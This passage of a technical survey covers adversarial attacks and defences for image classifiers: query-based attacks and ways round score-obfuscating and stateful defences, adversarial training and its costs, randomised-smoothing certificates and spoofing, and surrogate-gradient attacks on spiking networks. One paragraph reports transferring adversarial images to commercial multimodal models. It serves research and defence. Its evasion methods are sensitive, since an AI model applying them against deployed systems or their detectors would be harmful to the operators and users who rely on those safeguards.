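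A decision-based attack uses only the model's top label. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the model misclassifies and uses binary search to move it towards the original image, stopping at the boundary where the label changes. It then tries random steps around that point and averages their directions, after reversing those that give the correct label. The average points away from the correct class, so the attack takes a step that way, returns to the boundary closer to the original, and repeats. This can take thousands of queries, sometimes tens of thousands.

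A transfer attack may not need to query the target during the search, because it searches on a substitute model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes earlier work in which attackers had no training data and built the substitute from the target's predictions.

### Averaging out noise

Several defences add random noise to the input, the scores or values inside the network, so the attacker can't tell whether a step or the noise lowered the margin. Dashtbani and colleagues instead propose Random Logit Scaling, which multiplies all the raw scores by a new random number for each query and never changes the label.

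The usual answer is EOT, in which the attacker sends each candidate picture several times and averages the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues added EOT to Square Attack and tested it on CIFAR-10 with up to 1,000 search steps per picture. The table gives success rates and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Defence | One query per candidate | Ten queries per candidate |
|---|---|---|
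| Noise on the input | 56.8% (48 queries) | 82.7% (1,829) |
| Noise on the scores | 56.5% (56) | 69.9% (2,380) |
| Noise inside the network | 58.9% (49) | 71.6% (3,539) |
| Random scaling, factor 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% (47) | 55.5% (5,164) |

Averaging is a poor way to attack random scaling, the defence that looks best here. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 6 and 1, so the first leads the second by 4 and the third by 9. If the defence multiplies all the scores by 3, the leads become 12 and 27, and their ratio is still 4/9. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the label is about to change, so an attacker could minimise it and avoid the randomness. The attacker needs only the scaled raw scores, which are available under the defence's own threat model.

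### Scores that mislead the search

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence, AAA, that changes the scores after prediction so that progress looks like failure. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each. If b is the start of the interval that contains the true margin M, the simpler version, AAA-linear, aims to report

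2b + τ − M

With τ = 6, the defence reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards the step. The label stays the same, and users still get usable confidence scores because the reported margin is never far from the true one.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%. The same network defended with AAA-linear kept 80.59%, and an adversarially trained model kept 67.44%. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker who searched in the opposite direction could lower AAA-linear's accuracy from 81% to 57% in 100 queries. They therefore designed AAA-sine, whose reported margin rises and falls in a smooth wave as the true margin shrinks. AAA-sine kept 76% accuracy against the same reversed search.

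That test reversed the search direction once and kept it reversed. PendulumAttack, by Dashtbani and colleagues, instead reverses direction whenever the search makes no progress for k steps in a row. Each stretch of the wave misleads either attackers trying to lower the reported margin or those trying to raise it, but never both. With k = 10 and up to 10,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% to 81.4%. The average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946, probably in part because climbing out of a dip in the wave can also take the attacker back to where it came from.

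Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested the same tactic on ImageNet with 2,500 queries in *Dashed Line Defense*. On a WideResNet, robust accuracy fell from 52.4% to 36.8% with AAA-sine and from 73.4% to 22.2% with AAA-linear. The linear version does worse because its reported margin rises steadily as the attacker approaches the end of an interval and then drops sharply, so a search that alternates between climbing and descending gets past the defence.

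### Two replies from 2026

Fu and colleagues' own defence is meant to mislead the search in both directions. It cuts each interval into narrow stripes and reports alternate stripes on two different lines. If r is the distance of the true margin from the start of its interval, b, the lines are

upper: b + hτ + (1 − h) · r
lower: b + hτ − h · r

With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, these become 1.8 + 0.7r and 1.8 − 0.3r in the first interval. Suppose the true margin is 3 and falls on the lower line, so the defence reports 0.9. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 2, the defence reports either 1.2 or 3.2. Both are higher than 0.9, so a search for lower reported values stops. A search for higher reported values stops in the same way on the upper line.

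They tested four versions of Square Attack: the standard one, one that reverses when it stalls, and two that sometimes accept a picture that scores worse. The lowest accuracy on the defended WideResNet was 60.9%, under simulated annealing, which accepts such pictures less often as the search goes on. But annealing also left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack left it with 1.6%. Annealing was a weak attack at this query budget, so 60.9% is poor evidence of what a good adaptive attack would achieve.

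All four versions also treat the reported margin as the true margin, although the formula is easy to invert. In the first interval, reported margins are at least 1.8 on the upper line and at most 1.8 on the lower line. A reported margin of 0.9 must therefore come from a true margin of 3, and a reported margin of 3.2 from a true margin of 2. An attacker who knows τ and h can recover the true margin from each answer and run the standard attack as if there were no defence. Keeping τ and h secret would be weak protection, because they are the same for every query and the jumps in the reported margin would probably reveal them.

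Javeri and colleagues' gradient confusion is harder to undo. For each input, the defence uses the model's real gradients to choose new output probabilities so that the gradient of their margin points as far as possible from the true gradient. It keeps the predicted label and limits the total change to the probabilities. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of images against this defence, compared with 43.4% against AAA-sine and 99.4% with no defence. The defence increases running time by about 15%. It also distorts the probabilities about twice as much as AAA does, which matters to users who rely on the model's confidence.

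The adaptive tests of gradient confusion used averaging and PendulumAttack, both taken from attacks on other defences. Gradient confusion is deterministic, so ten identical queries return the same answer each time, and averaging them only uses up the attacker's query budget. On an ImageNet vision transformer, averaging succeeded 24.0% of the time and PendulumAttack 30.1%, while the standard Square Attack under an ℓ∞ budget had reached 33.8%. Neither adaptation seems to have helped, so it remains unclear how well the defence would withstand an attack designed for it.

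Random scaling, AAA, the dashed lines and gradient confusion all leave the winning label unchanged, so they do nothing against a decision-based attack. Their designers mostly accept this but point out that such an attack needs more queries. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) quote prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, so even ten thousand queries would cost no more than $15.

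### Systems that remember queries

Stateful defences treat a long series of nearly identical pictures as suspicious. They store past queries and reject new ones that are too similar, or ban the account that sent them. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced the best-known of these defences and reported that it often detects an attack after a few queries.

Blacklight coarsely rounds the pixel values of each queried picture, cuts the picture into short overlapping windows, and computes a hash of each window. A hash is a code that changes completely if any rounded value in the window changes. Blacklight keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint and rejects the query if about half of them match a stored picture's fingerprint. All accounts share one store, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker.

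A rough calculation shows how much a picture must change to evade Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight rounds values on the 0–255 brightness scale in steps of 50, then hashes windows of 20 values. If every value moves by 1, about one in 50 crosses a rounding threshold, and a window keeps the same hash with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Most hashes therefore match, and Blacklight rejects the query. If every value moves by 5, the probability falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the query passes. The usual budget in these tests allows each value to change by almost 13.

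Feng and colleagues' attack, OARS, finds the necessary distance by trial and error, based on which queries the defence rejects. To estimate a gradient, it first sends a few pictures with a medium amount of random noise. It increases the noise if Blacklight rejects too many of them and reduces it otherwise, continuing this binary search until it finds the smallest amount that usually passes. OARS uses the same method to tune the step size and the distance at which the search for the decision boundary stops. When the defence rejects a query, the attack draws another.

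| Attack on Blacklight | Data | Success before | Success with OARS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (scores) | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square (scores) | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| NES (scores) | ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square (scores) | ImageNet | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | ImageNet | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |

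The 0% success rates are partly due to the original attacks stopping at the first rejection. Drawing another query after each rejection, without tuning any distances, raised the success rate of SurFree, a decision-based attack, from 0% to 79% on CIFAR-10. Getting past the defence also added little cost. NES needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, so Blacklight added less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

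When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, so that it also rejected pictures less similar to earlier queries, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time by making its queries differ more from one another. An older defence that bans accounts was even less effective. The unmodified Square Attack succeeded against it on 98% of pictures, using two accounts on average.

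Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found that attackers can also evade Blacklight by shifting one pixel in each window by a full rounding step. They also found that stills from surveillance cameras caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. In their ImageNet test, 42% of the queries it flagged were harmless. Their replacement adds secret randomness to the rounding and then checks how the scores change over time. An attack's queries build on earlier answers, so their scores drift, whereas the scores of similar camera stills should vary without a trend. Only 6% of the queries this system flagged were harmless.

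Lee and colleagues report that the OARS attack has to change a picture so much to escape the similarity check that it no longer produces a usable adversarial example. An attacker might still succeed before being detected. Detection took about 45 queries on average on ImageNet. Square Attack needs only 74 on average against an undefended model, so it probably succeeds on some pictures in fewer than 45.

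### Black-box attacks on robust models

The same attacks do much worse when the model itself has had adversarial training. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on two ImageNet models of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with a simple form of adversarial training. With perturbations limited to 4/255, Square Attack's success rate fell from 79.04% on the ordinary model to 16.06% on the robust one. Every attack that relied on transfer alone succeeded less than 3% of the time against the robust model.

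AutoAttack, with access to the weights, succeeded on 43.84% of pictures against the robust model, so Square Attack missed most of the weaknesses that a white-box attacker could find. Unlike the output defences, adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained ImageNet model classified 66.3% of them correctly, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary model and 77.2% for the model with AAA.

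The transfer attacks failed partly because their substitutes had only ordinary training. Djilani and colleagues repeated the experiment with robust substitutes against Swin-L, one of the most robust models they tested. The success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several substitutes and uses queries to adjust the weight given to each, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Publishing a robust model therefore gives attackers a better substitute for attacking other robust models.

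## Adversarial training and certified defences under attack

Adversarial training and certified defences are the two families of defence whose central claims have mostly survived adaptive attacks. Evaluators can measure an adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack, but later attacks can lower that figure. A certified defence includes a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the output. Both protect only a small region around each input and usually make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

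### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget, averaged over the data:

minimise over θ:  E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],  with the maximum over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. The program attacks each batch of training images using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten attack steps per image, a common choice, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

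Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 under the attack by Athalye and colleagues in 2018. Its designers had already tested it for all five warning signs of gradient masking. A variant called cascade adversarial training kept only 15% at about half that ε. It trains a second network on adversarial examples made for a first one, and uses only single-step attacks on the second network to save time.

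Years of better attacks have lowered the 2018 result by only about three points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the model's robust accuracy as 44.04% at 8/255, almost the same budget as in 2018. The robust accuracy of many other defences from that period fell to zero.

### From 44% to 74%

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for a given input, and do not run an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, although the organisers exempt those with provable guarantees. The benchmark tests every model with AutoAttack, and its leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy that any other attack has achieved.

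These entries show how the best CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 have improved:

| Year | Training data | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 only | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Plus unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Plus extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Plus 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Plus 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

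Much of the gain came from data. A network with the same architecture as the 2020 one, but trained without the extra images, has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, almost nine points lower. The 2024 record still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The best robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets, at 42.66% on CIFAR-100 and 59.68% on ImageNet, where the budget is only 4/255.

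The record model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so they used a diffusion-type generator to make 6,000 times as many. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller models and fitted the loss to a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

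where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Other terms adjust B and E for the quality of the synthetic images. Even with perfect synthetic data, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times the record model's training. Extrapolating that far is risky, but the curve gives little reason to expect that more computing power alone will solve the problem.

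To find out where the 90% limit came from, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the record model. They could not reliably recognise the original object in 727 of them. Some showed nothing clear, while others seemed to show an object from another class. Assuming people would correctly label every image that the model got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. An attack on a robust model at 8/255 therefore sometimes changes what the picture shows, and in those cases a model counts as robust if it gives the original label, even though that label no longer fits.

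Leaving out the 727 images raises the model's score to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the score, because the raters never saw the attacked images that the model had classified correctly. The sample of raters was also small, with only three people, and not very independent, because they came from the research team.

Large commercial models are still vulnerable to old attacks. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on public image encoders and transferred the resulting images to commercial models that read images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across six models and two groups of tasks, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time.

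### When the training attack is weak

Let A(x) be the change that the training attack finds for image x. Training minimises L(f_θ(x + A(x)), y), which is close to the worst-case loss only if the attack is strong. Training can lower this loss by making the model correct for every change within the budget, or by making the attack fail.

Suppose the worst altered version of an image has a loss of 6. A strong attack finds a version with a loss of 5.8, and the training update corrects most of the problem. If an added component hides the gradient, the attack finds only a version with a loss of 0.2, and the update has almost nothing to correct. The network can then finish adversarial training nearly as vulnerable as an ordinary one. This is how thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all undermined the adversarial training that their designers combined with them.

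Adding a component to a finished robust model can also make it worse. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features around their average. SODEF, whose apparent benefit Lee and Kim had already traced to a faulty gradient, adds a layer defined by a differential equation. RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 page give these robust accuracies:

| Added component | Base model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
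|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Every row shows a gain under AutoAttack but a loss under a better attack. The better attack was gradient descent with BPDA for MeanSparse, and adversarial examples transferred from the base model for SODEF. The comparison slightly favours the base models because attacks have been tailored to them less, but a different attack on the CIFAR-100 base model lowered its accuracy by only 0.01 points. The differences of half a point may mean little, but those of more than two points are harder to dismiss.

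### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely say how accurate a model would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel (*VanillaBench*, 2026) worked this out for 186 models from RobustBench. The table shows the robust models' average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points. The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

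| Benchmark | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with the same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate, since the best ordinary models also have better architectures. It may still understate the loss of accuracy, because many robust models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked. The 2024 record model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on RobustBench, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional images. Bunzel also ranks the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, based on its AutoAttack score.

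Designers can recover some accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, one such mixture has 85.21% accuracy without an attack and 38.72% under attack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 listed by Croce and colleagues has 76.52% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 64.02% and 34.96%. If a share q of inputs are adversarial, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

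34.96 · q > (76.52 − 64.02) · (1 − q)

which requires q to be above 26%. Few systems face that many attacks. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, however, and an operator for whom a successful attack is far worse than an ordinary mistake would accept the robust model at a much lower q.

### Changes the model did not train on

Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms. An ℓ2 attack can concentrate its change on a few pixels and alter each far more than the training examples did. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten robust models. Its reference table lists at least one network with a larger network's accuracy, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

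Adversarial training can also make a model more sensitive to kinds of change it wasn't trained to resist. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three models with ℓ∞ adversarial training got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which is very different from making small, independent changes to pixels. The fog result is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

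### Proofs about a whole region

A certified defence checks every permitted input at once instead of searching for one that fools the network. Interval bound propagation does this by passing ranges through the network. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second outputs a value between 0.5 and 1.1. The method repeats this calculation at every layer. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the input ranges can change the prediction.

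Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are much too wide because it does not track how values depend on each other. If two units both output x, their difference is always zero, but when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives the difference a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate over the layers, so designers have to train the network to keep its bounds narrow.

A Lipschitz bound K limits how fast the predicted label's lead over the other labels can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is m, the label cannot change within a distance of m/K. According to *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), certificates based on this bound can be ten times faster to compute than those from randomised smoothing, but they often guarantee smaller distances and suit fewer architectures.

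Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them with a base classifier, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this majority vote.

### Where the smoothing radius comes from

Let p be the probability, above one half, that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of x as "cat". An attacker moves x by v. The proof requires finding the lowest probability "cat" could have after the move, when p is the only thing known about the base classifier.

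The classifier assigns "cat" to some region S of possible noisy images. The noise around x falls in S with probability p, and after the move the cloud of noise has its centre at x + v. At any point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

exp( ( v · (z − x) − ‖v‖²/2 ) / σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of v. The worst possible S has the required probability p under the original cloud and as little as possible under the moved one, so it consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v. That side must have probability p under the original cloud, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

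The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖v‖ towards the boundary, so the remaining probability of "cat" is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ )

This stays above one half, and "cat" stays the majority label, as long as ‖v‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the majority label, whatever method the attacker uses.

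In practice, the program estimates p from samples and uses a lower confidence bound. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to about 1.9. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling error, and a large radius requires many runs of the network. These runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel.

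### Attacks outside the certified norm

Changing each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of (8/255) · √3,072, or about 1.74. This is larger than the certified radius of 0.64, so an attack that makes such a change does not refute the proof. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.74 can be certified only if the base classifier gives another label on no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000.

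Cullen and colleagues give a general conversion between norms. For a picture with d values, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees safety against ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d, which here is 0.64/55.4, or about 3/255. Rotating or shifting the picture is a bigger problem, since moving a sharp edge by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 change that people hardly notice.

### The limit in high dimension

The factor √d makes smoothing a poor way to certify ℓ∞ robustness for large images. With p = 0.9, certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.36, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. On ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, certifying 4/255 requires a standard deviation of 4.7, which is too much noise for any classifier to recognise much.

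Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. Suppose the noise η has mean zero and an average variance of s² per input value. An attacker adds εv to the picture, where v assigns +1 or −1 to each value.

1. Averaged over all sign patterns, the variance of v · η is s²d, because the terms that link different pixels cancel. At least one pattern therefore has a variance no higher than s²d.
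2. For that pattern, the attack shifts the signed sum of the pixel values by εd.
3. Consider a base classifier that answers "cat" when this sum is less than halfway along the shift. By Chebyshev's inequality, the noise carries the sum across the halfway point with a probability of at most 4s²/(ε²d).
4. If s is below ε√d/4, that probability is less than a quarter. The classifier answers "cat" more than three-quarters of the time before the attack and less than a quarter of the time after it.

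A certificate based only on p must account for this classifier, so it can't guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of ε when p is three-quarters. The noise must grow at least in proportion to √d. For ImageNet at 4/255, ε√d/4 is about 1.5, which is more than the full range from black to white. The argument doesn't rule out certificates that use additional facts about the base classifier, and it doesn't apply to ℓ2 changes, for which the Gaussian radius has no factor of d.

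### Spoofed certificates

An adversarial input can carry a valid certificate for its wrong label. The attacker uses EOT to average the gradient over the smoothing noise and searches for an image that the base classifier mislabels in nearly every noisy copy. The system then outputs the wrong label with a large certified radius, which an operator may take to mean that the input is safe.

The proof implies that the attacker must change the picture by an ℓ2 distance of at least R + R′, where R is the original picture's certified radius and R′ is the altered picture's certified radius for a different label. The two certified regions cannot overlap, because no picture can have two majority labels. Adding 0.03 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture makes it look only slightly lighter, but gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.66. If the original radius is 0.64, that leaves room for a spoofed radius of up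 to about 1.0. A spoofing attack can therefore drop the ℓ2 limit and penalise abrupt changes instead, which keeps a large total change inconspicuous.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label but does not show whether someone has tampered with the input. As an extreme example, they describe a classifier that gives every picture the same label with probability 0.75. It certifies every picture but is nearly always wrong when there are many classes. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, and they recommend showing them only to trusted users.

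### Rounding errors in verifiers

A proof may assume that a network computes with exact numbers, but the network rounds its results when it runs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so (100,000,000 + 3) − 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 3. If a network's decision depends on such a sum, a verifier can prove one label while the running network returns another.

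Someone who supplies a network for certification could build in such a sum deliberately. If the supplier hasn't done this, an attacker would search for inputs where the winning label's lead is close to zero, because a tiny rounding error can change the predicted label there. The verifier also rounds, so it may report a lower bound slightly above the true minimum. A sound verifier must round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and account for the order in which the deployed software adds numbers.

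These errors break the implementation that users rely on, but the mathematical theorem still holds. Cullen and colleagues describe most certification code as far from ready for deployment. They point to differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data by adding noise, where close study of real software exposed rounding problems that the theory did not cover.

### Whether certification means security

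Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Users who hear "guaranteed" may drop other precautions, although the guarantee covers only small changes measured in one norm, and the certified label may be wrong. Choosing between methods is also hard, because papers seldom compare how much time and memory the methods need, and the main verification competition covers only methods that propagate bounds. Most tests use a few standard image datasets, and a certified radius of 2 on those is little help in judging the risk in a different application.

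They accept the reply that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but expect the language of guarantees to cause complacency that outweighs the benefit. They give no measurements to support this prediction.

Their observation that certificates do not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones matters less if there is a known limit on how far the attacker can change an input. Suppose an attacker can move a picture by at most ε, and the system certifies the picture it receives for a radius greater than ε. The original picture then lies inside the certified region and has the same label, so the attack did not change the label. The label can be wrong only if the model would have got the original wrong too. Spoofing becomes a danger when the attacker can exceed the limit, and a norm rarely limits real attackers.

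A correct certificate is the only robustness claim that no later attack can overturn, as long as the attack stays within the perturbations the certificate covers. Measured figures such as DiffPure's can fall whenever someone improves the attack. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network that is proved robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 on 32.24% of test images. It classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. But it classifies only 44.73% correctly without any attack, and its proved figure is less than half the 73.71% measured for the best adversarially trained model.

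## Attacks on spiking and graph neural networks

PGD needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, and an input that can change by small amounts. A spiking neural network's output changes in jumps. In a graph, a link between two points either exists or doesn't, so the smallest possible change is to add or remove one. Researchers in both fields had to find substitutes for PGD, and weak substitutes made many models look more robust than they were.

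### A neuron that fires or stays silent

An ordinary artificial neuron passes on a number. A spiking neuron sends either a spike or nothing at each of several time steps, somewhat like a nerve cell, and specialised chips can run such networks on very little power. The common "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron follows two rules:

u[t] = λ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + I[t]
s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ θ, otherwise 0

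Here u is the neuron's potential, I the weighted sum of the spikes it receives, θ the firing threshold, and s the output. The factor λ makes the potential leak away over time, and the factor (1 − s) resets it to zero after a spike.

Suppose a spiking neuron has a leak factor λ of 0.5 and a threshold θ of 1, and receives an input of 0.6 at every step. Its potential rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so it fires at the third step. It also fires at the third step for any constant input between 0.58 and 0.66, but at 0.67 it fires one step earlier. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so PGD has no useful gradient.

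Designers face this problem before any attacker does, because training needs gradients too. Their solution is a surrogate gradient, which keeps the real threshold on the forward pass and uses the slope of a smooth curve on the backward pass, as BPDA does. With x as the distance of the potential from the threshold, a popular choice is

g(x) = α / ( 2 · [1 + (π·α·x/2)²] )

The number α sets how sharp the surrogate is. With α = 2, the slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.29 half a unit away, while with α = 20 it is 10 at the threshold and 0.04 half a unit away. A sharp surrogate is closer to the real step, but most neurons are too far from the threshold to pass on a useful signal. A flatter surrogate lets the signal through, but that signal may point in the wrong direction.

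### How much the surrogate matters

The surrogate isn't part of the finished network, which needs only its weights and thresholds to run. The attacker can choose any surrogate, and the choice largely determines the result. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, attacked one CIFAR-10 network with a single gradient step of 8/255, changing only the surrogate:

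| Attacker's surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Narrow rectangle | 27.2% |
| Triangle | 41.3% |
| Rectangle used in training | 52.4% |
| Wide rectangle | 64.1% |
| Arctangent (the formula above) | 68.6% |
| Bell curve fitted to the network | 79.6% |

The bell curve is their own method. Its width equals the standard deviation of the potentials in the running network, so it is wide where potentials vary widely and narrow where they cluster. It outperformed the other five surrogates on all six networks they trained, without using any information about the training. Keeping the training surrogate secret therefore offers little protection.

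Many-step PGD shows little difference between the surrogates on an ordinarily trained network, because the attack already succeeds 99.8% of the time with the training surrogate. On an adversarially trained network, the success rate was 28.2% with the training surrogate and 62.2% with the bell curve. A poor surrogate therefore distorts results most for models claimed to be robust.

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, warn that the common practice of attacking with the surrogate gradient used in training can give a false sense of security. They run each attack separately with several surrogates of different shapes and widths, and count the attack as successful if it works with any of them.

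### Gradients of firing rates

An attacker can also ignore individual spikes instead of choosing a better curve for each one. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Bu, Ding and colleagues tested whether the order of spikes matters by randomly shuffling every neuron's output over time, which preserves the number of spikes but destroys their order. Accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.5% in one typical network on CIFAR-10, and from 77.0% to 75.4% in a network for event-camera recordings. These networks seem to encode information mainly in how often their neurons fire.

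The attack therefore sends the gradient back through firing rates. If r is a neuron's firing rate, I its average input and r′ the rate of a neuron that feeds it, then

∂L/∂r′ = ∂L/∂r · ∂r/∂I · ∂I/∂r′

Only the middle factor needs a substitute. For a neuron without a leak and with constant input, the firing rate rises roughly linearly with the input until the input reaches θ, when the neuron fires at every step. In a real network the input fluctuates, so Bu and colleagues extended the linear range to 2θ, with a slope of 1/(2θ), to keep strongly driven neurons from losing their gradient. The method also saves memory, since the attacker needn't store the potentials at every time step.

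Later tests of rate gradients gave mixed results. Lun and colleagues found that they raised PGD's success rate on their adversarially trained network from 28.2% to 46.5%. On a spiking transformer for ImageNet, the rate attack succeeded only 2.8% of the time, so using it alone would have made the model seem nearly immune, although the attack using the training surrogate succeeded 99.9% of the time.

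### A sharpness for every neuron

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) gives each neuron's surrogate curve its own sharpness, α, and updates it during the attack. Let G(d) be the share of the curve's area that lies within distance d of the threshold when α = 1. When G(α·d) is close to 1, a neuron at distance d from the threshold is far out in the tail of its curve, and its gradient has almost vanished.

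The curve is highest at the threshold and falls on both sides, so G rises quickly and then levels off. For a function of that shape, Jensen's inequality gives

average of G(α·d) ≤ G(α · average of d)

An attacker who wants the average to stay at or below some level A can therefore set

α = G⁻¹(A) / average of d

With the arctangent surrogate and A = 0.87, the numerator is about 3.07. A neuron whose potential is typically 0.1 from the threshold gets a sharpness of about 31, and one that is typically 1.0 away gets about 3. The attack keeps a running average of this distance for every neuron, time step and image, and adds a small allowance for variation, which makes the curves slightly flatter. The evaluator tries several values of A and keeps the most effective.

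Even with better gradients, PGD failed to converge after hundreds of steps. PGD moves every pixel by a full step, including pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign. Wang and colleagues' stable adaptive PGD averages recent gradients and divides the average by a measure of their size, so pixels with inconsistent gradients move less. It also limits each pixel's move to the current step size.

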